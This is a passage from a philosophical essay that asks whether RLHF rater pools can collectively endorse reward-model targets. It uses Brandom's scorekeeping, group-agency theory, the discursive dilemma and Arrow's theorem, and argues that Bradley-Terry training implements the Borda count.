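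Wanderer argues that this account is incomplete. A person who fails to answer a challenge loses her entitlement, just as she would by answering badly. But her silence can count against her only if someone put the challenge to her and she recognised it. If Ana was at home and didn't hear Carla's challenge, she has not failed to answer it. A challenge is therefore an act that one person addresses to another, and it binds them both whether or not the second person replies. Wanderer contrasts it with a simple request for reasons, which implies no doubt about the claim and which, he stipulates, a person may ignore.

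Brandom later accepted that challenges must work in this way, but his basic I-thou relation doesn't require anyone to address anyone. In 2010 he explained that "I" stands for the perspective of acknowledging a commitment and "thou" for the perspective of attributing one, and that any situation with both perspectives has an I-thou structure. On that definition, a man on a station platform who silently notes what a stranger has promised on the phone stands in an I-thou relation to her.

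Wanderer, in *An I without a You?*, argues that a practice of giving reasons needs more than individuals keeping private records of each other's claims. Suppose A makes a claim and B tells her, "No, that's false." If A merely records two conflicting claims, each removes the other's default support and she reaches an impasse. If she sticks to her own claim and records that B holds the opposite one, she has dismissed him as mistaken. In both cases, B's objection gives her nothing to answer. Wanderer compares a challenge to giving a present, a single transaction in which the giver and the recipient both have to recognise their roles. A has to recognise that *you* are challenging *me*, and adding entries to her private record won't give her that recognition.

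Wanderer seems right about challenges, and the name "I-thou" suggests more than Brandom's definition includes. The argument against communal attitudes holds either way, because jurors and lawyers are both individuals. But the dispute does affect how much endorsement requires. If endorsing something means that others can ask you to answer for accepting it, then recording people's choices isn't enough to show that they endorse anything, because someone must also be able to ask them to answer for those choices.

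### Applying the argument to a rater pool

Brandom was not writing about AI, but his argument is applied to it here. In the earlier example, 73 of the 100 settled raters prefer answer A to answer B. A developer might say that the raters as a body endorse the resulting score.

**Who endorses the score?** Each rater accepted at most that one answer was better than another for one prompt. None of them saw the score or agreed to what the developer would do with it. A rater among the 73 might think A slightly better and be dismayed to learn that the trained model almost never gives B. The reward model also scores answers to prompts that no rater has seen, so no rater has taken a view on those answers. The researchers who looked at how the reward model performed and decided to train with it did accept the scores, and others can ask them about that decision.

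The reward model can't take their place. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's scorekeeping to argue that a language model's outputs enter human conversation but the model undertakes no commitments, so only people can answer for what it produces. He thinks this would hold however capable the model became, because having a commitment depends on one's position among people who can challenge and sanction one another. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. That general claim is controversial, and no test of a model's behaviour could count against it. But a reward model is an easier case, since it only produces a number and can't give reasons for it.

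The developer set no threshold for deciding what the pool accepts. With two answers, the fitted score is higher for whichever answer raters choose more often, so 51 percent is enough. If the developer had required a three-quarters majority before saying that the raters preferred anything, the 73 would have fallen short and the pool would have had no view.

Training then determines how strongly a majority preference affects the model's answers. Suppose β, the strength of the push toward high scores, is 5 and the model starts out giving two answers equally often. After training, it gives the preferred answer 73 percent of the time if 55 percent of raters prefer it, and 88 percent of the time if 60 percent do. The developer may have good reasons for setting β at 5, but those reasons will concern how well the model works, and the raters have no part in them.

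Where only one rater judges each comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, there isn't even a share to compare with a threshold.

The developer chose the experts by screening applicants, and it wrote their instructions. It can justify its choice for tasks such as spotting false dates or broken computer code, because it can test raters on cases where it knows the answer. No comparable test exists for how much an assistant should warn a climber about the risks of climbing alone. If the developer picks raters who agree with its own researchers on such questions, their later agreement with those researchers shows mainly that the screening worked.

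Statistical weighting can involve the same choice, less visibly. A method that gives less weight to raters whose ratings fit the common scale poorly infers expertise from a pattern of behaviour, which Brandom said nobody can do. It can't distinguish a careless rater from one who has thought hard about solo climbing and disagrees with the rest.

**Who counts as a member?** If members are the people who ought to conform to a group's norms, we need to know who ought to conform to the pool's preference for A. The 27 raters who preferred B have no such duty, since the developer asked for their honest opinions and they gave them. The raters do share some commitments, as the bank employees do. They agreed to follow the developer's instructions when they took the job, and a rater who ignored them would be doing the job wrong. But because the developer wrote those instructions, agreeing to them makes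 the raters its contractors rather than a community whose shared standard the score expresses.

The developer could say that the real community is much larger, perhaps all English speakers, and that the raters are a sample of it, so the pool itself doesn't need to be a group. But the developer then has to show that the sample resembles the larger community, which raises the questions about thresholds and experts again. The 27 may also represent millions of people who are competent speakers and reasonable adults, and nobody could exclude them from the community for preferring B.

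The raters may still have shared standards. They very likely agree about many things, and they might agree about more if someone brought them together. But a file of comparisons records regularities in behaviour, and Brandom's argument implies that such a record, however long, can't establish a communal attitude by itself.

### The reply that engineers need only a useful summary

An engineer could accept all of this and say that it doesn't matter. A consumer price index combines thousands of prices into one number that no shopper endorses, and statisticians defend their choice of goods by what they want the index to measure. Similarly, a developer needs a number that leads to better answers, whether or not anyone endorses it.

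The reply succeeds as a defence of the method, because the training doesn't depend on the raters being a community. Developers who don't claim that the raters collectively hold a view don't need a threshold for when they do. They can choose the rater pool, the weighting and β by testing the resulting models.

But she then has to say what the summary is useful for, and to whom. In the imagined admissions chatbot case, an accurate summary of the customers' feedback would not show that pleasing most of them justified the harm to poorer students. A developer who claims only to have a useful summary also cannot claim the protection from error that Wright's 1980 account would give to a target matching the community's agreement, because a summary can match the judgments perfectly and still be a poor guide.

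The developer also can no longer pass challenges on to the raters. Wanderer distinguishes between two ways of relying on what someone tells you. You can take her word for it, and then she is responsible for defending the claim and you can send doubters to her. Or you can treat her statement as evidence because people like her have usually been right about such things, even if she doesn't know that she is reliable. Then you are drawing the inference yourself and have to defend it.

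A useful summary is evidence of this second kind. Suppose a climber asks why the assistant keeps warning her about solo climbing, and the company replies that people prefer answers with warnings. If that means only that most raters chose such answers, she can accept that and still ask why it should decide how the assistant treats her. The company can't refer her to the raters, who never committed to defending the policy. It has to give its own reasons, which she can dispute. Perhaps it would say that warnings prevent accidents or that most customers like them.

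Companies therefore have to choose between the modest claim that the score is only a convenient statistic and the impressive claim that it is what humanity wants. Fossen calls practices "farcical" when people merely treat them *as if* they created genuine commitments and entitlements. The word would fit a company that made the modest claim to its engineers and the impressive one to the public. To make the impressive claim honestly, the company would need a group that could adopt the view as its own and answer for it when the climber complained.

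## Groups that can hold attitudes of their own

People treat a court's ruling as the court's own even if one judge dissented, and a company's promise of a refund as the company's own even if most employees have never heard of the customer. Brandom made an exception for organised bodies of this kind. Whether a pool of raters could be such a body depends on what enables a group to have a view.

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, Christian List distinguishes three things people mean when they talk about what a group thinks. An *aggregate attitude* is a summary of the members' attitudes under some rule, such as majority. An observer can compute one even for people who share only a year of birth. A *common attitude* is one that every member holds and believes the others hold, with each member also believing that the others believe this, and so on. Banknotes keep their value because people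 have common attitudes about them. A *corporate attitude* belongs to a group that is itself an agent, which for List means that it has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and can act on them. A court or a company can be such an agent, but the people who happen to be in Times Square cannot.

By these definitions, the raters' preference for answer A over answer B is an aggregate attitude. It isn't a common attitude, because 27 of the 100 settled raters prefer B. If the raters hold this preference as a group, it must be a corporate attitude.

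### Three consistent raters and an inconsistent majority

Suppose three raters are deciding whether a model should explain how to pick a lock. They all accept the rule that the model should answer if and only if the request is legitimate and the answer is low-risk. They judge the case as follows.

| | The request is legitimate | The answer is low-risk | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
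| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent. Rater 2 believes that the user has locked himself out, but worries that burglars could use the instructions. Rater 3 distrusts the user but thinks that anyone could find the instructions in a library. The majority, however, holds that the request is legitimate, that the answer is low-risk, and that the model shouldn't answer. Together, these judgments contradict the rule that all three raters accept.

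Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, describes the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*. Legal doctrine required a new trial if the defendant's confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. A majority of the justices accepted each claim, but only a minority accepted both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, showed that the problem can arise in any group that has to judge connected questions, and they called it the *discursive dilemma*.

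If the raters vote on legitimacy and on risk, then apply the rule to the results, the model answers. If each rater applies the rule privately and the group votes only on the conclusion, the model refuses. Two groups whose members have the same opinions can therefore reach opposite decisions.

The same thing could happen in training. A developer who asks these raters only whether the model should answer will collect two votes for refusing, and a reward model fitted to their choices will favour refusal. Another developer might ask them about legitimacy and risk separately, then write the majority's verdicts and the shared rule into a constitution. A model trained on that constitution would answer. Each developer could truthfully say that its model reflects what most of the raters think.

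### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. They assumed that every member has a view on every question, never accepts both a statement and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from her views. They then asked whether any procedure could give the group a set of views that meets the same standard, while satisfying three conditions:

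- It works for every possible combination of such individual views (*universal domain*).
- It counts everyone equally, so that swapping two members' views makes no difference to the result (*anonymity*).
- It treats all statements alike, so that if the same people accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither (*systematicity*).

No procedure satisfies all three when a group of two or more people must judge two independent statements and whether both are true. The three raters show why. Exactly two of them accept "the request is legitimate", two accept "the answer is low-risk", and two accept "these are not both true". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must accept "these are both true", because it needs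 a view on that question, and so it must also accept that the request is legitimate, which it has rejected.

Adding pairs of raters with opposite views extends the argument to any larger odd number. An even-sized group can split equally over whether both statements are true, and the procedure then has to accept either that claim and its denial, or neither.

The theorem allows for votes that don't end in contradiction, but it implies that a group must give something up to be safe from contradiction whatever its members think. List and Pettit describe how real groups do this.

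Some groups reduce the range of disagreement. Suppose the members can stand in a line, perhaps from most cautious to most permissive, so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If the number of members is odd, the majority's views will match those of the person in the middle, and will be consistent because hers are. The three lock-picking raters can't be lined up this way. Discussion might make it possible, although List and Pettit leave open how well discussion brings people's views closer together.

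Other groups give someone the authority to keep their policy coherent, as companies do with directors, or they settle certain questions first and derive the rest from those answers. The raters would do the latter if they voted only on legitimacy and risk. This works if the members agree on which questions come first, but they may not. A rater might be more confident that a model shouldn't teach lock-picking than she is of any risk estimate, and so conclude that the risk can't be low.

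A group can also guarantee that its views are consistent by requiring very wide support. If there are k yes-or-no questions, it accepts a statement only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do. With three questions, the threshold is two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject any one accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all, and her views are consistent. But with ten questions the threshold is nine-tenths, and a group that needs so much agreement will often be unable to decide anything. Under this rule, the three raters would have no collective view about the lock.

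Porello looks for a solution in logic instead. In the system he uses, "both are true" can mean that one coalition of members accepts both claims, or that each claim is accepted by some coalition, possibly a different one. Separating the two meanings removes the contradiction from the majority's record in cases like this one. Someone still has to decide which meaning the rule for answering requires, and the model's behaviour depends on that choice.

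### Views that are not a tally

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. A group can pursue goals only if its views are consistent enough to act on, and majority voting on each question cannot guarantee this. A group that stays consistent must therefore be ready to overrule its majority on some point, so you can't always tell what it thinks about a question from what its members think about that question.

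A group can reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In the 2002 paper, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so every claim has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. If they vote on the claims and follow the result, the company will do something that none of its owners favours. The group could instead reject the sacrifice and, for consistency, one of the claims, but it would then go against the majority view on that claim.

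A group's decisions also need to be consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, it has to make them or reverse one of its earlier decisions, unless it is willing to borrow. It needs people who remember those decisions and a way of changing them.

A group can have attitudes of its own without a mysterious group mind. List holds that the members' attitudes and other contributions still determine what the group thinks, but that the group's view on one question may depend on the members' views on many. He compares this to the way a person's beliefs depend on her brain without any one belief matching a particular set of neurons.

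Departing from the majority isn't enough to make a group an agent, however. A statistician could discard the three raters' votes on the conclusion and derive a consistent set of views from their other votes, but the raters would be no more of a group than before. List describes the output of such a rule as something the group might rationally endorse *if* it were to act as an agent. A developer therefore can't turn a rater pool into an agent by choosing a more sophisticated formula, because the group itself has to keep its views consistent and act on them.

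### Joint commitment

In *Modelling collective belief*, Margaret Gilbert (1987) argued that what a group believes depends on what its members undertake together, and that there is an analogous kind of group preference. On her account, a group doesn't believe something just because most of its members do, even if they all know what most of them believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* presents her example of a company with two committees made up of the same people, who all think, and know that the others think, that the offices are too small. If only the buildings committee has taken up the matter, it can hold that the offices are too small while the pensions committee has no view.

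On Gilbert's account, the buildings committee has a *joint commitment*. By her definition in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015), people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it as a body. Roughly, this commits them to speaking and acting together as a single person with that belief would. Gilbert thinks people often use "we" in this way. "We want to win" can express a commitment the team has taken on, rather than report that each player wants to win.

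A joint commitment gives the parties a claim on one another. If two friends are walking together and one strides ahead, the other can complain, while a stranger who happens to be going the same way can't. A joint commitment to a view gives the parties the same kind of claim. In an example of Gilbert's that Kocourek discusses, a poetry club meets to interpret poems. Suppose it settles on a reading of one. A member who privately disagrees can say so if she makes clear that she is speaking for herself. If she contradicts the club's reading without warning while speaking as a member, the others can rebuke her.

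Kocourek objects that people can commit themselves to doing something but not to believing something. If a colleague asks someone to believe that the offices are too small, she cannot just decide to believe it. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* raises a similar worry, that Gilbert has described a way of acting together rather than genuine belief. It explores another way of understanding joint commitment that would avoid this problem.

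The objection matters less for a training target, because endorsement doesn't require private belief. The poetry club can answer for its reading of a poem whatever its members privately think of it. A group's size doesn't rule out joint commitment either. *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's book of that name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that she applies the account to long-running activities of large populations, such as supporting political institutions.

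### Actors without collective minds

"Collective Actors without Collective Minds" (2015), by the philosophers González de Prado Salas and Zamora-Bonilla, draws on Brandom's account of scorekeeping to explain group beliefs in terms of commitments and entitlements. Groups can have both, as individuals can, so the explanation doesn't require a collective mind.

When an airline announces that it will refund cancelled flights, a passenger treats the airline as committed to refunding hers. If it refuses, she can quote the announcement, and the airline has to pay, give a reason or withdraw the policy. The clerk who writes to her may think the policy foolish, but his opinion doesn't change what the airline owes her. Individuals still do all the assessing, as Brandom required, but one of the parties they assess is an organisation.

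Others can't turn a group into an actor just by holding it to a commitment. Left-handed people wouldn't become an actor if a newspaper demanded that they apologise for something, for example. González de Prado Salas and Zamora-Bonilla refer both to commitments that participants undertake and to those that others attribute to them. For a group to undertake a commitment, somebody must be able to speak for it, and the group must have some way to respond when others object.

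Groups with this ability still differ from people in that a board can adopt a position because it is profitable, whereas an individual usually can't believe something for money. Some philosophers conclude that groups only *accept* claims rather than believe them, as a lawyer accepts her client's story for a trial. González de Prado Salas and Zamora-Bonilla later replied that the norms of belief apply to groups too, although groups can break them more blatantly. If a tobacco company declares cigarettes safe because that helps sales, critics can still fault it for ignoring the evidence.

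### Testing a rater pool

In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, so the raters could probably tell that they had colleagues. But for most comparisons, only one rater gave a judgment, so raters would not usually have known what their colleagues thought of the same cases. Knowing that they had colleagues is not enough for a common attitude, which requires everyone to agree and to know that they agree.

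People can also be wrong about what others in their group think. List cites a survey finding that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. A rater who hears that "people prefer" answers with warnings might likewise assume that most of her colleagues feel strongly about warnings, when many of them only slightly preferred those answers.

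Raters' commitments are mostly to the developer. A rater who clicks at random breaks his agreement with the developer, but he breaks no promise to the other raters, even if they disapprove. In this respect, raters are more like strangers going the same way than friends on a walk together. Raters who talked to each other might jointly commit to something small, such as always marking down an answer that invents a quotation. That would be a group view in Gilbert's sense, but it would be about a working convention rather than the score.

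The usual method doesn't require the pool to make its views consistent. If the lock-picking raters answered all three questions for a developer, none of them would learn that the majority had contradicted itself, and they would have no procedure for deciding which verdict to drop. The fitted scores do have a kind of consistency, since they put any set of answers in a single order even if the majority's preferences are circular. This consistency comes from the formula, which would also put random choices in a single order.

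The pool cannot be held responsible for the result either. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes three conditions from *Group agency* for holding an agent morally responsible. The agent must face a choice between better and worse options, have the understanding and evidence to judge them, and have the control to choose between them. A rater comparing two answers meets these conditions, so someone could reasonably criticise her for preferring an answer she knew was dangerous. But neither she nor the pool controls how the developer combines her choice with others, how hard it trains the model toward the score, or whether it releases the model.

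A typical rater pool therefore has no attitudes of its own under any of the three accounts. A developer could change this by letting its raters meet, elect a committee, see how the trained model behaves and reject the training target if they disliked it. The pool might then acquire views of its own, even if its members gave the same ratings as before. Public consultations sometimes include such steps.

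Pettit thinks that individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how they could take that step unless they were already a group agent. In practice, groups often avoid the problem because particular people set them up. For example, founders register a company under existing law and appoint its first directors. The developer is the obvious candidate to set up a group of raters, since it already has the organisation that they lack.

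### The developer as the one who endorses

The developer writes the instructions and adopts the result. Its committees make decisions and its staff carry them out, so it fits List's description of a group agent well.

The company can also revise its views. Suppose its constitution requires the model to answer legitimate, low-risk requests, but its reward model scores refusals higher for some of them, as could happen with the lock. An engineer can report the conflict, and the company can change the constitution, collect new comparisons or decide that such requests are riskier than it had thought. Companies often leave such conflicts unresolved, but List points out that individuals are inconsistent too, and that only pervasive irrationality would count against treating an organisation as an agent.

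On Gilbert's account, the people who approve a target at a meeting, including those who argued against it, can jointly commit to it as a body. González de Prado Salas and Zamora-Bonilla's account fits this case even more easily, because customers, journalists and courts already hold companies to what they announce. If the climber from the earlier example complains about the warnings, the developer can defend them, change them or admit a mistake.

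A developer doesn't have to agree with the raters to endorse a target. It might train a model to give warnings because most raters chose them, even though its own managers find them tiresome. It has then endorsed the policy of giving warnings, and customers' tastes may be a good enough reason for that policy. If it also states that solo climbing is dangerous, it needs evidence about climbing, which the raters' preference for warnings doesn't provide.

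The developer also doesn't have to approve each score separately. No employee could read every answer that a reward model might assess, but List notes that a state can have attitudes, through its intelligence services for example, on matters that most of its citizens have never thought about. A developer that chooses to rely on a reward model is in a similar position to an employer who delegates work. It may deserve less blame for a bad answer it didn't foresee, but it is still accountable for the decision to delegate and for how carefully it checked.

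The model is a less promising candidate. Dai argues that AI systems fail the conditions in *Group agency*, and particularly doubts that they have the necessary control. Someone who disagrees could still accept that the developer had endorsed the target, since the developer chose it before training the model to satisfy it.

### Does this change the subject?

A natural objection is that the original question was about the public. A company's policy of caution doesn't tell us whether humanity prefers cautious answers, because the company's authority to speak for itself doesn't extend to speaking for the public.

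The objection is right that the developer's endorsement is no evidence of what the public thinks. But if the raters can't endorse the target as a group, and the developer can and does, then the target expresses the developer's endorsement. This changes the subject only if we have already assumed that the target must express the public's endorsement.

An ambassador can act on behalf of a government because the government appoints, instructs and can recall them. The public hasn't appointed an AI company to decide what people value, so a company can't claim to endorse the target on the public's behalf in the same way. Customers can stop paying, but the company learns little from this about which of its policies they reject, and people who don't use the product can't even do that.

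The company could claim instead that it has measured what the public wants and is only carrying it out. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, deny that there is a collective will people could identify without some procedure. They think computed summaries can be reasonable representations of it and help people reflect on what they share and where they differ. But these summaries are fallible, and Revel and Pénigaud warn against using them to make binding decisions. A training target is closer to a binding decision than to an aid to reflection, because users have to deal with the model's behaviour whether or not they recognise themselves in the summary.

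Identifying the developer as the endorser therefore answers only part of the objection. It establishes who must give reasons for the target, but a company can take full responsibility for a decision it had no right to make alone. Dai recommends treating AI as the outcome of a political process in which people's goals conflict and each person's goals deserve respect. On that view, a climber who accepts that the company answered her complaint honestly can still ask why her preference counted for so little against the majority's. Part of the answer is the rule the company used to combine the raters' judgments.

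## The aggregate as the result of a voting rule

An aggregate of raters' judgments might be like the result of a vote, produced by a procedure that takes in people's comparisons and returns a ranking of answers. When a climbing club votes on where to go for its summer trip, members who lose can object to the voting rule, or to a ballot that left out the best valley, without assuming that the club has a preference of its own.

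Economists call such a procedure a *social choice rule*. This view avoids Brandom's objection to communal attitudes, because a voting rule only has to specify how many votes it takes to win, and an option can win without the community accepting anything. But reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose a climber asks a model about a solo route. Answer A describes the route, answer B describes it and adds a warning, and answer C gives only the warning. Three raters rank the answers from best to worst.

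| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Rater 1 dislikes warnings and Rater 2 insists on them. Rater 3 would rather the model didn't help with solo climbing, but thinks that if it does, it should leave out the warnings. Each ranking makes sense, but two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

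The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and there is none here. Whichever answer the model gives, two of the three raters would have preferred the same other answer. The raters could vote on two answers and then put the winner against the third, but the result would depend on the order. C wins if they start with A against B, and A wins if they start with B against C.

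The lock-picking raters' majority judgments on three connected questions contradicted each other. A Condorcet cycle can arise from the single question of which answer is best, with only three options. If each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, three voters produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, about 6 percent. Cycles become more common as options are added.

### Arrow's theorem

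The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) whether a better rule could avoid the problem. He considered rules that take a ranking from each person and return a single ranking for the group. The group's ranking may contain ties, but it can't go in a circle. In the version that is now standard, Arrow set four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
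- If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B. This is *unanimity*, or Pareto optimality.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, so it makes no difference where anyone puts C. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others think.

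Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people greater than one.

The three raters help to explain why. Under independence, a rule that treats all raters alike and all answers alike can use only the number of raters on each side of a pair, so it has to treat every two-to-one split in the same way. If the majority always wins, their rankings produce a cycle, and if the minority always wins, the cycle is reversed. The only remaining option is to make every two-to-one split a tie. But if two raters rank the answers A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B, then A ties with C and C ties with B, so A has to tie with B, although all three raters prefer A to B. Arrow's theorem is stronger, because it shows that treating people unequally doesn't help unless one of them is a dictator.

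Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that the properties worth having in a voting rule depend on what the decision is for. They therefore call it naive to dismiss democracy based on direct public input on the grounds that, roughly, no one can combine people's preferences in a reasonable way. They also point out that voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas in training each rater sees only a few of an unlimited number of answers, and the developer wants scores for answers that nobody has compared.

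### Does a society need a consistent ranking?

Arrow's result seemed to show that a democratic society could not be rational. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, the American economist James Buchanan (1954) replied that nobody should have expected it to be. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has irrational preferences. But a society has no preferences apart from those of its members, so it can't be rational or irrational. Buchanan thought that people who complained about a society's inconsistent choices were treating it as an organism with its own purposes.

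Buchanan even saw an advantage in cycles. If no option can beat all the others, a group that loses one vote can find partners and win a later one, and no majority can dominate a minority permanently. Majority rule lets a society try a policy, find out what is wrong with it and replace it.

His argument supports Brandom's, and it removes one reason to think the raters must collectively have a ranking. But the advantage he saw in cycles depends on repeated votes. A trained model keeps giving the answer that won until the developer retrains it, and the raters who lost cannot form a new majority in the meantime. The developer also has to make the model do something, even if society has no preference about it.

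The American political scientist William Riker drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He attacked the idea, which he called populism, that elections reveal what the people want and that governments ought to do it. Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, and he thought none of them was clearly the fairest. Voters can also misreport their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite had proved in the 1970s that under any non-dictatorial rule for choosing one winner from three or more possible winners, a voter can sometimes gain by doing so. Whoever controls the agenda can also arrange the order of votes. An observer therefore can't tell from the result whether the winner was popular or the losers were outmanoeuvred. Riker concluded that "the will of the people" has no meaning that could justify a policy. He still valued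 elections because they allow voters to remove officials.

Gerry Mackie, also a political scientist, replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003). Riker had illustrated his argument with episodes from American history, including the struggles over slavery before the Civil War. Mackie reexamined these and other published cases and argued that nearly all the supposed cycles rested on mistakes about what the people involved preferred. Real preferences are not random, since people who live in the same society and argue about the same issues tend to have preferences similar enough that cycles are rare and reasonable rules usually agree. Mackie also rejected the independence condition as a requirement of fairness.

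Mackie's argument about elections is stronger than Riker's, since the mere possibility of a cycle doesn't make an actual landslide meaningless. But Mackie's defence is harder to apply to a rater pool, because it relies on evidence about what particular electorates wanted, and a developer with one judgment for most comparisons has little such evidence. Parties and public debate also narrow the options in an election to a few that people understand, while the options in training are whatever answers a language model produced. Riker's remaining argument for voting, that it lets people remove their officials, doesn't help the developer either, because raters have no such power over it.

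### Interests and judgments

The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Social Choice Theory: A Re-examination*, distinguished between two tasks that people had confused because the same mathematics describes both. A group may want to combine its members' interests, as when people with competing needs divide a budget. Or it may want to combine their judgments, as when a committee's members disagree about which policy would be best for everybody. A condition that is reasonable for one task may be unreasonable for the other.

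Sen used the division of a cake to illustrate what goes wrong when a rule for combining people's interests ignores who is badly off. Suppose three people each want as much cake as possible and decide by majority vote. Two of them can always vote to take a slice from the third, even if she already has the least. The vote accurately records everyone's preferences but not who is worst off, which is the information that matters most to a fair division. If the three were instead judging which of two bridges is safer, how badly off each of them was would be irrelevant, and what each knew about bridges would matter much more.

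Raters' comparisons mix interests and judgments. One rater prefers an answer without a warning because warnings annoy her. Another prefers a warning because he thinks it would save lives, although he has never climbed anything. The first is reporting an interest and the second is making a judgment, but both do it by choosing an answer. If the developer wants to combine interests, it needs those of the people the model will affect, and many raters have no stake in solo climbing. If it wants to combine judgments, it should ask whether the raters know anything about climbing accidents.

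In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) make the related point that when people legitimately disagree because their values or priorities differ, tests like Arrow's conditions may be more suitable than treating the disagreement as noise. Their distinction does not match Sen's exactly, since people can also make conflicting judgments about what would be best for everyone without anyone being careless.

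### The rule that reward training applies

Developers who train a reward model apply a social choice rule, whether or not they chose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in machine learning generally as implicit rules of this kind. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the rule is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. In training, an answer's *Borda score* is the share of comparisons it would win against randomly drawn alternatives.

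The theorem that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for this setting concerns answers to a single prompt. If r is the set of scores that minimises the loss, then for any two answers y and y':

r(y) > r(y') if and only if Borda(y) > Borda(y')

It depends on four assumptions. First, the developer has unlimited data and so knows exactly what share of raters prefer each answer in every pair. Second, each answer can receive any score, regardless of the others' scores. Third, both answers in a comparison are drawn at random from the same distribution, which Siththaranjan and colleagues take to be uniform. Fourth, the loss has a minimum at finite scores, which they guarantee by adding a penalty for large scores.

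Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the version without the penalty. Raising an answer's score slightly changes the loss in proportion to the gap between how often the formula predicts that the answer will win and how often it actually wins. At the minimum, no small change can reduce the loss, so the gap is zero for every answer. This gives

Borda(y) = the average over all answers z of 1/(1 + exp(-(r(y) - r(z))))

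where a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it increases as r(y) increases. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score too. The equation goes back to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the climber. A describes the route and B adds a warning, as before, but C is now a clumsy version of B that repeats the warning three times. The 51 raters who dislike warnings rank them A, B, C. The other 49 rank them B, C, A. The developer samples all pairs equally often. The results below leave out ties of an answer with itself, which doesn't affect the order here.

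| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | 49% | | 100% | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | | 0.245 | -0.80 |

A beats each of the other two answers, so there is no cycle and A is the Condorcet winner, but training gives B the highest score. The fitted scores predict that B would win 67 percent of its comparisons with A, but B actually wins 49 percent. If the model starts out giving the three answers equally often and β, which sets how strongly training favors high scores, is 5, the model will end up giving B about 97 percent of the time.

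If the developer deletes C from the data, A wins with a Borda score of 0.51 to B's 0.49. No rater has changed her mind about A or B, and no rater wanted C. Arrow's independence condition forbids this. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit satisfies his other conditions, at least in the idealised setting, but violates independence.

B would still score higher if A had a larger majority, such as 60 of the 100 raters. A scores higher only if more than two-thirds of the raters prefer it. If the data contained eight clumsy versions of B instead of one, A would need more than 90 percent.

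### What "the group prefers B to A" means

In this example, the sentence is true if it means that B wins a larger share of its comparisons than A does when the alternatives are A, B and C. It is false if it means that most raters prefer B to A. It is also false if it means that the raters would choose B when offered A and B, assuming they decide by majority. Whether B wins the larger share depends on the list of answers as well as on the raters, and the developer supplied the list.

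The result is still defensible, because nobody ranks B last, while 49 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptance over intense support, so it tends to pick compromises over divisive answers. For an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, a compromise may be better than the answer 51 percent like best. The standard criticism is that such a rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

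The economist Eric Maskin (2025) made a more general case in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, arguing that Arrow's condition is too strict because it excludes any evidence of how strongly people feel. He replaced it with a weaker condition that lets the group's ranking of A and B also depend on how many options each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with Arrow's other conditions, the equal-treatment requirements familiar from majority rule, and a mild consistency condition. In the example, the 51 raters put nothing between A and B, while the 49 put C between them, which on Maskin's view is a reason to give the 49 more influence.

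His defence works best when the options are reasonably varied, as candidates in an election usually are. C is an option only because a language model wrote two versions of the same answer. Including C usefully shows that the 49 prefer even a clumsy warning to none, but the 51 could not show a similar preference because nobody offered them a clumsy version of A.

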